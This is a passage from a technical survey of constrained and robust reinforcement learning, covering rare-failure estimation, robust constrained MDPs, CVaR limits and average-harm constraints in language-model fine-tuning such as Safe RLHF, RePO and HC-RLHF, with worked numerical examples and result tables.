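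The experiments tested five agents on each of two simulated tasks, driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts.

| Task | First failure: random | First failure: guided | Failure rate: random | Failure rate: guided |
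|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so estimating its failure rate reliably by random sampling would have taken longer than training. Searching for failures reduces testing much more when the goal is to find one failure than when it is to estimate the rate, because finding one requires locating only one kind of failure, while the estimate must account for every kind.

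The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in related ways. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may direct tests away from it, and the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Rare behavior in language models

A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce a thousand harmless responses and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely response. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

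The count depends on an automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, these errors alone would produce at least one flagged response for about 63% of requests at this sample size.

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities with importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how much more or less likely it is under the original. They mix the two models so that every response the original can produce can still be sampled. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably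 predict the probability for another.

Other methods don't use an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort toward partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive sampling to the model's activations, because text is discrete and hard to change in small steps.

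A developer also needs to know about requests that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest requests in an evaluation to the riskiest in a much larger deployment:

1. For each request, estimate the probability q that the model produces the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert q to a score, −ln(−ln q).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests above each score.
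4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment.

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln q by the same factor. Suppose the line gives q = 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest request in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The factor is then 2/3, so the forecast is about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the riskiest in 10,000, and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using evaluations of 100 to 1,000 requests and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and it was too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were too low in 72% of cases, probably because such a fit mostly reflects ordinary requests.

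Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment requests come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt. With only ten points, the line is sensitive to which requests happen to be in the evaluation.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can be wrong. Random variation in the top scores tends to make it too high, while a tail heavier than exponential or a rare kind of request missing from the evaluation makes it too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behavior was beginning a response with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

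Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They split the training inputs into a small "evaluation" set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the first to the second. The model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they ignore any part of the update that would raise a risk score. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs by a factor of about 60, and it lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against risk did. They prefer extrapolation to importance sampling partly because deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even in a test.

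### Choosing a policy by its estimated cost

All the confidence bounds above assume that the evaluator chose the policy before seeing the test data. If the policy was chosen because its measured cost on that data was low, the estimate is biased downward. Suppose a designer trains 20 agents on the two-action task with an average-cost limit of 25, and every agent takes the risky action in 30% of episodes, so its true average cost is 30. In a test of 100 episodes, each agent has a 16% chance of a measured average of 25 or less. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 passes, and if the designer deploys that agent, its true average cost will still exceed the limit.

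For a fixed policy, the measured average equals the true average in expectation. For the lowest of several measured averages, Ĉ₁ to Ĉₖ, it does not:

E[min Ĉᵢ] ≤ min E[Cᵢ].

Each training update selects behavior by its estimated cost, and so favors behavior whose cost is underestimated. Suppose a shortcut earns extra reward but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per episode of incurring a cost of 1,000,000. About 90% of batches of 1,000 episodes will contain no such cost, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. A cost critic creates the same problem, because the agent favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The final policy therefore tends to depend on errors that make its cost look lower than it is.

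When failures are very rare, selection can also fail because the candidates look the same in testing. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different stages of training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so the results could not distinguish between them. With guided testing, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as a random choice among the 36.

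A conservative constraint gives some protection against estimation error. Tangri and Calliess point out that a policy that violates the Cantelli constraint, but appears to satisfy it because of estimation error, may still satisfy the chance constraint. This helps with moderate errors but not with events that are missing from the data.

The more general remedy is to test the final policy on new episodes that were not used in training or selection. This removes the bias, but a 1-in-10,000 event still has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 new episodes. The selection effect returns if the designer keeps testing new candidates until one passes. The designer can allow for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the planned tests. With 20 candidates, a test without failures then bounds the failure rate at about 6/n instead of 3/n, so each candidate needs twice as many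 episodes for the same bound.

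## Keeping a constraint when the environment changes

An agent at its cost limit has no margin for even a small change in its environment. For example, a Safety Gym robot at the usual limit of 25 is unsafe on 2.5% of its 1,000 steps. If the real floors are slightly more slippery than the simulated ones and the rate rises to 3%, its average cost rises to 30 and its policy is no longer feasible. No amount of further testing in the simulator would reveal this.

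In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues trained agents on ten simulated control tasks until the agents met a limit on average cost, and then altered the physics, for example by changing the length of a pole. Larger changes lowered returns and pushed costs further above the limit. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the gap between simulation and reality as a reason to combine constraints with robustness.

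### The robust problem

A robust CMDP replaces the single transition rule P with an uncertainty set 𝒰 of possible rules, or models. The cost limit must hold under every one of them:

maximize the minimum of E_P[total reward] over P in 𝒰, subject to E_P[C] ≤ d for every P in 𝒰.

Here E_P is the average when the environment follows model P. This version uses the worst case for the reward as well as the cost. Mankowitz and colleagues compare it with a version that uses the worst case only for the cost and measures reward in the training environment. They consider the second version especially useful where a change is likely to affect the cost much more than the reward. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) uses the first version, which also guarantees a minimum reward in every model.

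Suppose the uncertainty set for the slippery floors includes rates of unsafe steps up to 20% higher than in training. The policy's average cost in the training environment must then be at most 25/1.2, or about 20.8. The robust constraint still limits only the average cost, so in each model an episode may cost M or more with probability up to d/M.

### Rectangular uncertainty sets

With an arbitrary uncertainty set, even approximating the worst-case cost of one given policy is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. Most research therefore assumes that the set is rectangular, so that its parts vary independently. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, describe three types:

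- **sa-rectangular:** the next-state probabilities vary independently for each pair of state and action.
- **s-rectangular:** they vary independently for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in one state may depend on one another.
- **r-rectangular:** every transition is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, and these r distributions vary independently.

Independence makes it possible to find the worst case one step at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the worst-case future cost after action a in state s, and V(s) its average over the policy's actions. For an sa-rectangular set,

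Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ · max Σ p(s′)·V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over all distributions p that the set allows for that pair. An imaginary adversary can choose the worst p for each pair separately, because the choice at one pair doesn't restrict the choice at another. This is a Bellman equation with an extra maximum, and standard dynamic programming can solve it.

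The maximum can have a simple form. Wang and colleagues use contamination sets, in which each transition follows the training model with probability 1 − κ and can go anywhere with probability κ. The adversary always chooses the state with the highest future cost, so the maximum is (1 − κ) times the ordinary average plus κ times the highest V. With κ = 1%, the adversary would put a Safety Gym robot into a hazard zone about ten extra times per episode. Even if the robot left immediately each time, this would use up 10 of the 25 units of cost allowed.

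According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the best policy for an s-rectangular uncertainty set may need to depend on past states and actions. If the set is also convex and compact, some memoryless policy is optimal, and a robust Bellman equation identifies it. These results apply to problems without a cost limit.

Independence can also make the set too pessimistic. Suppose a delivery robot crosses two courtyards. The first costs 20 in a west wind and nothing in an east wind, and the second is the reverse. The wind keeps the same direction all day, so the robot's total cost is always 20, within its limit of 25. A rectangular set allows a west wind in the first courtyard and an east wind in the second, for a total of 40, so it rules out a policy that is feasible in either wind. An r-rectangular set can avoid some of this pessimism by linking states that depend on the same unknown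 factor.

Sets estimated from data can be pessimistic for another reason. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, allow the transition probabilities of each pair to differ from their estimates by at most ψ in total, where

ψ = √((2/n)·ln(S·A·2^S/δ)).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, n is the number of observed transitions for the state-action pair, and δ is the permitted chance that the true model lies outside the set. With ten states, four actions, 100 observations per pair and δ = 5%, ψ is about 0.52. The adversary can then move 26% of the probability at every pair at once. Reducing that share to 1% requires about 68,000 observations per pair.

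### Different worst cases for reward and cost

In an ordinary CMDP, the Lagrangian turns the problem into a single MDP with reward r − λc. In a robust CMDP, the model with the lowest expected reward may not be the one with the highest expected cost. The two expectations are then taken under different models, so the problem no longer reduces to a single MDP.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a counterexample with two states, which can stand for a robot working and charging. The robot earns 1 unit of reward for each step it works, and must spend some minimum discounted time charging, with a discount factor of 0.5. While working, it can request the charger, but the request fails with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. After one step of charging, it returns to work. Reward is lowest when requests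 fail 25% of the time, because charging takes time away from work, while charging time is lowest when they fail 75% of the time.

Suppose the robot must charge for 0.1 discounted steps. The best memoryless policy requests the charger on 42% of working steps and guarantees a reward of 1.727. The robot can instead randomize once, at the start of each episode. With probability 45% it requests the charger at every opportunity in that episode, and otherwise it never requests it. This mixture also meets the requirement and guarantees a reward of 1.755. In an ordinary CMDP, some memoryless policy would have exactly the same visit frequencies as the mixture. Here, a memoryless policy that matches those frequencies in one model does not match them in another.

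The dual problem also has the value 1.755, so for memoryless policies there is a duality gap of about 0.027. Even this small gap invalidates the argument that Lagrangian methods are safe to use. Wang and colleagues give a related example in which the set of worst-case visit frequencies over all policies is not convex. The linear program over occupancy measures requires this set to be convex.

### Where gradient methods get stuck

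In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out that dynamic programming is also unsuitable, because Bellman's principle of optimality can fail when there is a constraint. The main remaining option is to improve the policy by gradient steps on the Lagrangian, and they show that these steps can get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

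Their example has two models. Under the first, changing one action would improve the objective. Under the second, the same change would raise the constraint cost by as much. The two gradients cancel, so the algorithm leaves the policy unchanged, although changing the action in every state would give a better result. A slight modification of the example makes the policy a true local optimum. For γ = 0.99, its Lagrangian can be at least 18.6 units worse than the best, where each discounted total is at most 100. This can happen even at the optimal multiplier.

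Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues found that gradient methods can fail even without a constraint. In their example, which has three states and two possible models, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. An algorithm that starts at the first policy and takes small steps never moves far from it. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also constructs a case with a suboptimal local minimum, and proves that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard.

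Without a cost limit, sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets rule out such traps if every state can be a starting state. With constraints, they no longer guarantee this. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a robust CMDP has any feasible policy is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. Their proof uses many constraints, so it does not show how hard the problem is with a single cost limit.

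### Algorithms and what their proofs cover

Russel and colleagues avoid the conflict between models by using one shared worst-case model for both reward and cost. Their published algorithm selects this model by the objective, then updates the multiplier with the constraint cost measured in the same model. In the charging example, the robot would learn in the model where requests usually succeed, and requesting the charger on 14% of working steps would appear to be enough. In the model where requests usually fail, this policy charges the robot for only about a third of the required time. They report returns but not constraint violations for their experiment, an inventory problem with 100 observations per pair, so it does not test for this failure.

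Wang and colleagues also object that Russel and colleagues ignore how the worst model changes with the policy, so their update does not follow the true gradient. Wang and colleagues' algorithm finds separate worst cases for the reward and the cost and differentiates both correctly. It also adds a shrinking penalty on the square of the multiplier, like the regularized methods described earlier. After on the order of 1/e⁴ updates, it reaches a point where the gradient is within about e of zero. The policy then exceeds the limit by at most 2e, if the multiplier has stayed below a preset cap. This bound is useful, but the reward may be far from optimal, because the gradient is also zero at the suboptimal policies where gradient methods get stuck.

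Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tried to avoid these traps by not summing gradients. Their algorithm sets a target for the objective, treats it as one more limit, and looks for a policy that minimizes the largest violation. Each step reduces only the largest violation. If the resulting policy meets every limit, the algorithm tightens the target, and otherwise it relaxes the target. They describe this as the first method guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP.

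The guarantee was wrong. According to an erratum on the paper, one step of the proof is false in general, and the 2026 results on local minima and NP-hardness contradict the conclusion. The experiments are still informative. On random problems with five constraints and ten seeds, the algorithm quickly found feasible, low-cost policies in every setting. A standard Lagrangian method found no feasible policy in one of the two robust settings, and averaging its successive policies failed in the other.

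*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* also corrected its theorem after public review. Its algorithm, RRPO, uses no multiplier. If the worst-case cost is too high, the next update reduces it. If the worst-case reward has fallen too far below a recorded target, the next update raises it. RRPO also stores the best feasible policy it has found. The corrected theorem bounds the error in reward after T updates by a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest difference between any two models in the set. The permitted constraint violation has the same two parts. More training cannot remove the second part, so the guarantee is weakest for large uncertainty sets, where robustness matters most.

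In *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025) study tasks that never end, with a limit on the long-run average cost. Their method also works without a multiplier. They prove that it comes within e of both feasibility and optimality, using on the order of 1/e⁴ samples if some policy is strictly feasible and 1/e⁶ otherwise. The 2026 hardness result concerns discounted costs and many constraints, so it does not directly contradict theirs. But several published proofs of global optimality in this field have failed, so a designer should rely more on a measured worst-case cost than on a convergence theorem.

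### How much robust training helps

Mankowitz and colleagues give the most useful figures. They added robust training to two continuous-control algorithms, D4PG and DMPO. The agent acts only in the ordinary simulator, but at each step the simulator also calculates the next state in three altered versions of the task. The critics then learn from the lowest future reward and the highest future cost among these versions. The tests used six tasks, five seeds and nine or ten alterations that the agents had not trained on. In the table, overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not.

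| Taken at its worst in training | D4PG: return | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: return | DMPO: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Using the worst-case cost reduced the overshoot by more than a third, while using only the worst-case reward hardly changed it. Robust agents also earned higher returns in the altered tasks, although the results varied considerably. But the limit was only 0.1 or 0.115 on four of the six tasks, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit on those tasks. Training on three alterations did not protect the agents against all the others.

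On a walking task with altered thigh lengths, by contrast, the robust agents' costs stayed well below the limit in both the ordinary task and an altered one. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been too cautious. The researchers chose the alterations by hand, which they describe as common practice. When alterations are chosen this way, the size of the safety margin depends on how well the designer anticipates the changes.

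Other experiments found an effect in the same direction, but their results appear only in plots. Wang and colleagues tested contamination sets with κ of 20% and 30% on random problems, a frozen lake and a taxi task. Unlike ordinary constrained agents, their robust agents met the constraint in the worst case. In the RRPO experiments, agents trained on a grid where every move succeeded and were then tested on a slippery version. RRPO had learned a longer, safer path, while its non-robust counterpart took the shortest one. In a second task, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit. When gravity was 20% stronger than in training, RRPO had a much lower cost.

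### Protection from a CVaR limit

A CVaR limit gives some protection against a changed environment without any uncertainty set. A change in the environment alters the probabilities of trajectories, much as the adversary does in the dual form of CVaR described earlier. So if a policy has CVaR(C) ≤ d in training, and the change makes no trajectory more than 1/ε times as likely, the policy's average cost in the new environment is at most d.

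For ε = 2%, the permitted factor is 50. Suppose a robot's brakes fail in 0.1% of training episodes and in 2% of episodes in use, and nothing else changes. Trajectories with a brake failure become 20 times as likely, so the guarantee applies. A policy that meets an expected-cost limit of 25 in training could have an average cost as high as 500 in use.

The table gives the corresponding bounds for any change that makes no trajectory more than k times as likely, with d = 25, ε = 2% and non-negative costs.

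| Largest factor k | Expected-cost limit: average cost at most | CVaR limit: average cost at most | Chance constraint: violations at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 25 | 10% |
| 50 | 1,250 | 25 | 100% |
| 200 | 5,000 | 100 | 100% |

When k exceeds 50, the bound on average cost grows in proportion to k. This guarantee does not cover CVaR itself. After a change with k = 5, the worst 10% of episodes still have an average cost of at most 25, but the worst 2% may average up to 125. If brake failures never happened in training but can happen after the change, no finite k describes the change, and the CVaR limit gives no protection.

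Small changes at every step compound and quickly exceed the factor of 50. If each step in a trajectory becomes 1% more likely, the trajectory becomes more than 50 times as likely after 394 steps and about 21,000 times as likely (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰) after 1,000. Covering the full change would require an ε of about 0.005%, and a tail that small is very hard to estimate from data.

The slippery floors example shows both the problem and how conservative the condition is. Suppose each step is independently unsafe, with a probability that rises from 2.5% to 3%. An episode with 30 unsafe steps, the new average, becomes only 1.6 times as likely. Episodes with 49 or more unsafe steps make up only about 0.07% of episodes in the new environment, but they become over 50 times as likely, so the change falls outside the guarantee.

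Even without the formal guarantee, the CVaR limit would help here. A policy that is unsafe on 2.5% of steps has a CVaR of about 38, well above the limit of 25. To meet the limit, the robot would have to cut its rate of unsafe steps to about 1.5%, which would bring its average cost to 15. If the slippery floors raised that rate by the same half a percentage point, the average cost would be 20, still below 25. In this case, an expected-cost limit of 15 would give the same margin.

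A different kind of set can include outcomes that never occurred in the data. Chen and Doerschel build such a set from recent measurements of the disturbances to a system. It contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the measured one. This distance depends on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a little probability to a somewhat larger disturbance adds little distance, so the controller also accounts for disturbances larger than any it has measured. Their method applies to linear systems whose disturbances stay within known bounds.

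### Harms missing from the cost function

All the uncertainty sets above vary the transitions and keep the cost function fixed. Suppose a household robot's cost function counts broken vases but not injured pets. A robust constraint can keep the average number of broken vases within its limit in every home in the set. Injuring a pet has a cost of zero in all of them, so enlarging the set does not protect the pets.

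Robustness can even increase the risk to things the cost function leaves out. If the hallway with the vases has a slippery floor in some of the models, a robust agent may avoid it and drive through the room where the cat sleeps. This lowers the agent's worst-case cost but increases the harm that the cost function doesn't count.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues define a robust problem so that the cost function can also be uncertain. A designer who is unsure whether to count the number of collisions or their force could require the robot to meet a limit on both. If the transitions are known, gradient methods can minimize the worst of several costs without getting stuck in a poor local optimum. If the transitions are uncertain, the problem can again be NP-hard. In either case, the agent is robust only to the cost functions the designer lists, which might all omit harm to pets.

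A CVaR limit has the same gap, because an episode in which the robot injures the cat but breaks nothing has C = 0. Making such episodes 50 times as likely adds nothing to the measured cost.

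## Average-harm constraints in language model fine-tuning

Researchers have also applied expected-cost constraints to language models, using a learned estimate of how harmful a response is as the cost. These methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, a detailed answer to a question about laundering money may be what the user wanted but still be harmful. The constrained version trains a separate cost model on judgments of harm alone and limits the average cost this model assigns to the language model's responses.

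### A response as a short episode

In the CMDP, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each action adds its token to the text, so all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's sampling. The two scorers assign the reward and cost at the last token, based on the complete response. The episode cost C is the cost score of one response, and E[C] averages over prompts and the responses to each prompt. The state already contains the whole text, so the policy needs no state augmentation.

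The fine-tuning objective also includes a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This divergence measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ. The penalty helps preserve language quality and makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Their annotators labeled each response as harmful or harmless after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They then compared responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harm. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

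The cost model learns from both the comparisons and the labels. For responses A and B to the same prompt, it assumes that

P(A is more harmful than B) = σ(C_A − C_B) and P(A is harmful) = σ(C_A),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of zero therefore marks the boundary between harmless and harmful. Read as a probability of harm, a score of 5 corresponds to 99.3% and a score of −10 to about 0.005%.

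Dai and colleagues first state the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replace it with a limit on the average, E[C] ≤ d. They update the multiplier on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(E[C] − d),

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent scores stands in for E[C]. With α = 0.01 and λ = 1, an average cost 5 units above the limit raises λ by about 5%. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the same excess raises it by only 0.5%, so the penalty reacts slowly when harm returns after a long safe period.

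The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. In each round they labeled new responses, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained optimization. From the second round on, they added prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful responses.

| Round | Cost limit d | Starting λ | Cost model: correct label | Cost model: correct ranking |
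|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 95.6% | 74.5% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 84.5% | 76.1% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 85.9% | 74.2% |

Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

This result cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because the prompts, the scorers and the limit also changed between rounds. A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

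### Safety compensation

A model can have a low average cost and still give many unsafe responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation and gives an example with two prompts. The response to the first has a cost of −10 and the response to the second a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second response is unsafe.

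The RePO paper's experiments, which used five seeds, also produced this effect in training. The prompts were ones on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe according to the cost model. In the last steps of further fine-tuning with a limit on average cost, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe. With RePO, the method the paper proposes, only a few were.

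In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier λ falls while the average cost is below the limit, whatever the share of unsafe responses. The penalty λC also rewards lowering a refusal's cost from −5 to −10 as much as lowering an unsafe response's cost from 5 to 0. The first change does not improve safety and may only make the refusal more emphatic. Peng and colleagues warn that when low-cost responses compensate for high-cost ones, some responses can become overly restrictive while others remain unsafe.

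### Scores below zero

The robot tasks in earlier sections had non-negative costs, so a low-cost episode could at most leave its share of the allowance unused. But a language model's safe responses have negative scores, which add to the allowance. An earlier section showed that this kind of credit weakens the bounds on large losses.

Suppose no response can score below −L. Adding L to every score makes the scores non-negative, and Markov's inequality then gives, for M above d,

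P(C ≥ M) ≤ (d + L)/(M + L).

Suppose the lowest possible cost is −L and the average cost must not exceed d. If costs are non-negative, L is zero, and a limit of d = 0 rules out all harm. If L = 10, the same limit allows two-thirds of responses to have a cost of 5, provided the rest have a cost of −10. Lowering the limit to −3, as Dai and colleagues did, still allows 47% of responses to have a cost of 5. With a limit of 0, nearly all responses can be slightly unsafe, because one response at −10 offsets 99 at 0.1. If costs have no lower bound, a limit on the average does not limit the share of unsafe responses.

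The mix of prompts matters for the same reason. If 80% of prompts are everyday questions whose answers have a cost of −10, responses to the other 20% can have an average cost of 40 and still meet a limit of zero. In the earlier example of easy and hard starts, the hard starts could use only the allowance that the easy starts left unused. Here, adding recipe questions to the training set allows a higher average cost for responses to dangerous requests.

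### Penalizing each unsafe response

RePO replaces each cost with its positive part, so safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. For a given λ, the model maximizes

E[R] − λ·E[max(0, C)] − β·KL.

Every response in a batch contributes its reward to the update, and unsafe responses also contribute their cost C. The penalty weight λ grows in proportion to the average of max(0, C). If λ can grow without limit, the problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every response.

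This is an expected-cost constraint with a limit of zero on a non-negative cost, so λ can never fall, as an earlier section explains. A language model that samples from its full distribution also gives every possible response some probability, so it can't meet the requirement exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore cap λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another. Under the cap, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh some harm.

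The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, another method that limits average cost. SACPO learns directly from preference comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The cost-model columns and the GPT-4 column use different prompt sets.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
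| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the highest share of safe responses from both starting models. Safe RLHF's result with Llama shows compensation in a finished model, since its average cost was almost 7 units below the limit, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe. Unlike the robots that settled at their limits, this model ended far below its own, probably because Peng and colleagues did not let its multiplier fall below 1, so the penalty continued after the constraint was met.

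### High confidence about the average

Several later methods keep a limit on the average and strengthen it in other ways. HC-RLHF, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deals with estimation error. It splits the prompts into two sets and works in two stages:

1. Train on the first set with a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of cost to the average.
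2. Generate responses to the second set and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the limit, return "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The bound is the measured average plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the m test scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the measured average is normally distributed, the method returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. The normality assumption can fail badly when the average depends on rare, extreme costs, as an earlier section showed.

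Even with the guarantee, low-cost responses can compensate for unsafe ones. If half of 4,000 test responses have a cost of −10 and half a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, the standard deviation is 7.5 and the upper bound on the average is about −2.35. The model therefore meets a limit of zero with high confidence, even though half of its responses are unsafe. Applying the same test to an indicator cost would be more informative, because it would bound the share of unsafe responses. If 40 of the 4,000 responses were unsafe, that bound would be about 1.2%.

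In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the harm limit. If its true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 4%, so the result supports the promised rate but not a much lower one. Every candidate also passed the second-stage safety test, so these trials tested the pessimistic training more than the safety test.

Chittepu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29.

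### Comparing whole distributions

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance) compares the new model's distribution of costs with that of a reference model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) bases this comparison on first-order stochastic dominance. Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, so that 5% of responses have costs above Q(0.95). The new model's costs are stochastically smaller if its Q(q) is no higher than the reference model's at every q.

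The constraint in RAD is different:

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

The constraint adds up the gaps at quantiles where the new model is better and requires a total of at least κ. Quantiles where the new model is worse count as zero, so the constraint does not enforce dominance. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, while half of the new model's responses have a cost of −20 and half a cost of 30. The favorable gaps add up to 10, which meets the value of κ = 10 used in the experiments. But the average cost rises from 0 to 5, and half the responses are much worse. A limit of −10 on average cost would rule out this model.

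Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity does not certify dominance. Their theorem guarantees a risk reduction of κ minus the sum of the unfavorable gaps, and they report that these gaps typically approach zero as training converges. To enforce dominance, the constraint would have to require these gaps to sum to zero.

Even true dominance would apply only to the pooled distribution over prompts. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 5 on one prompt and −10 on another. A new model that swaps these costs has the same pooled distribution, so no quantile is worse, even though the second prompt now gets an unsafe response.

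RAD can also weight the quantiles, which connects it to the spectral risk measures described earlier. Besides weightings for VaR and CVaR, it has linear and exponential ones that rise steadily toward the highest costs. The next table compares RAD with Safe RLHF under a limit of −10. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B, which gave safe responses 55% of the time. The last three columns cover HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, and show how often GPT-4o-mini judged RAD's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's, equally harmful or more harmful.

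| Method | Safe, by cost model | Less harmful | Equal | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
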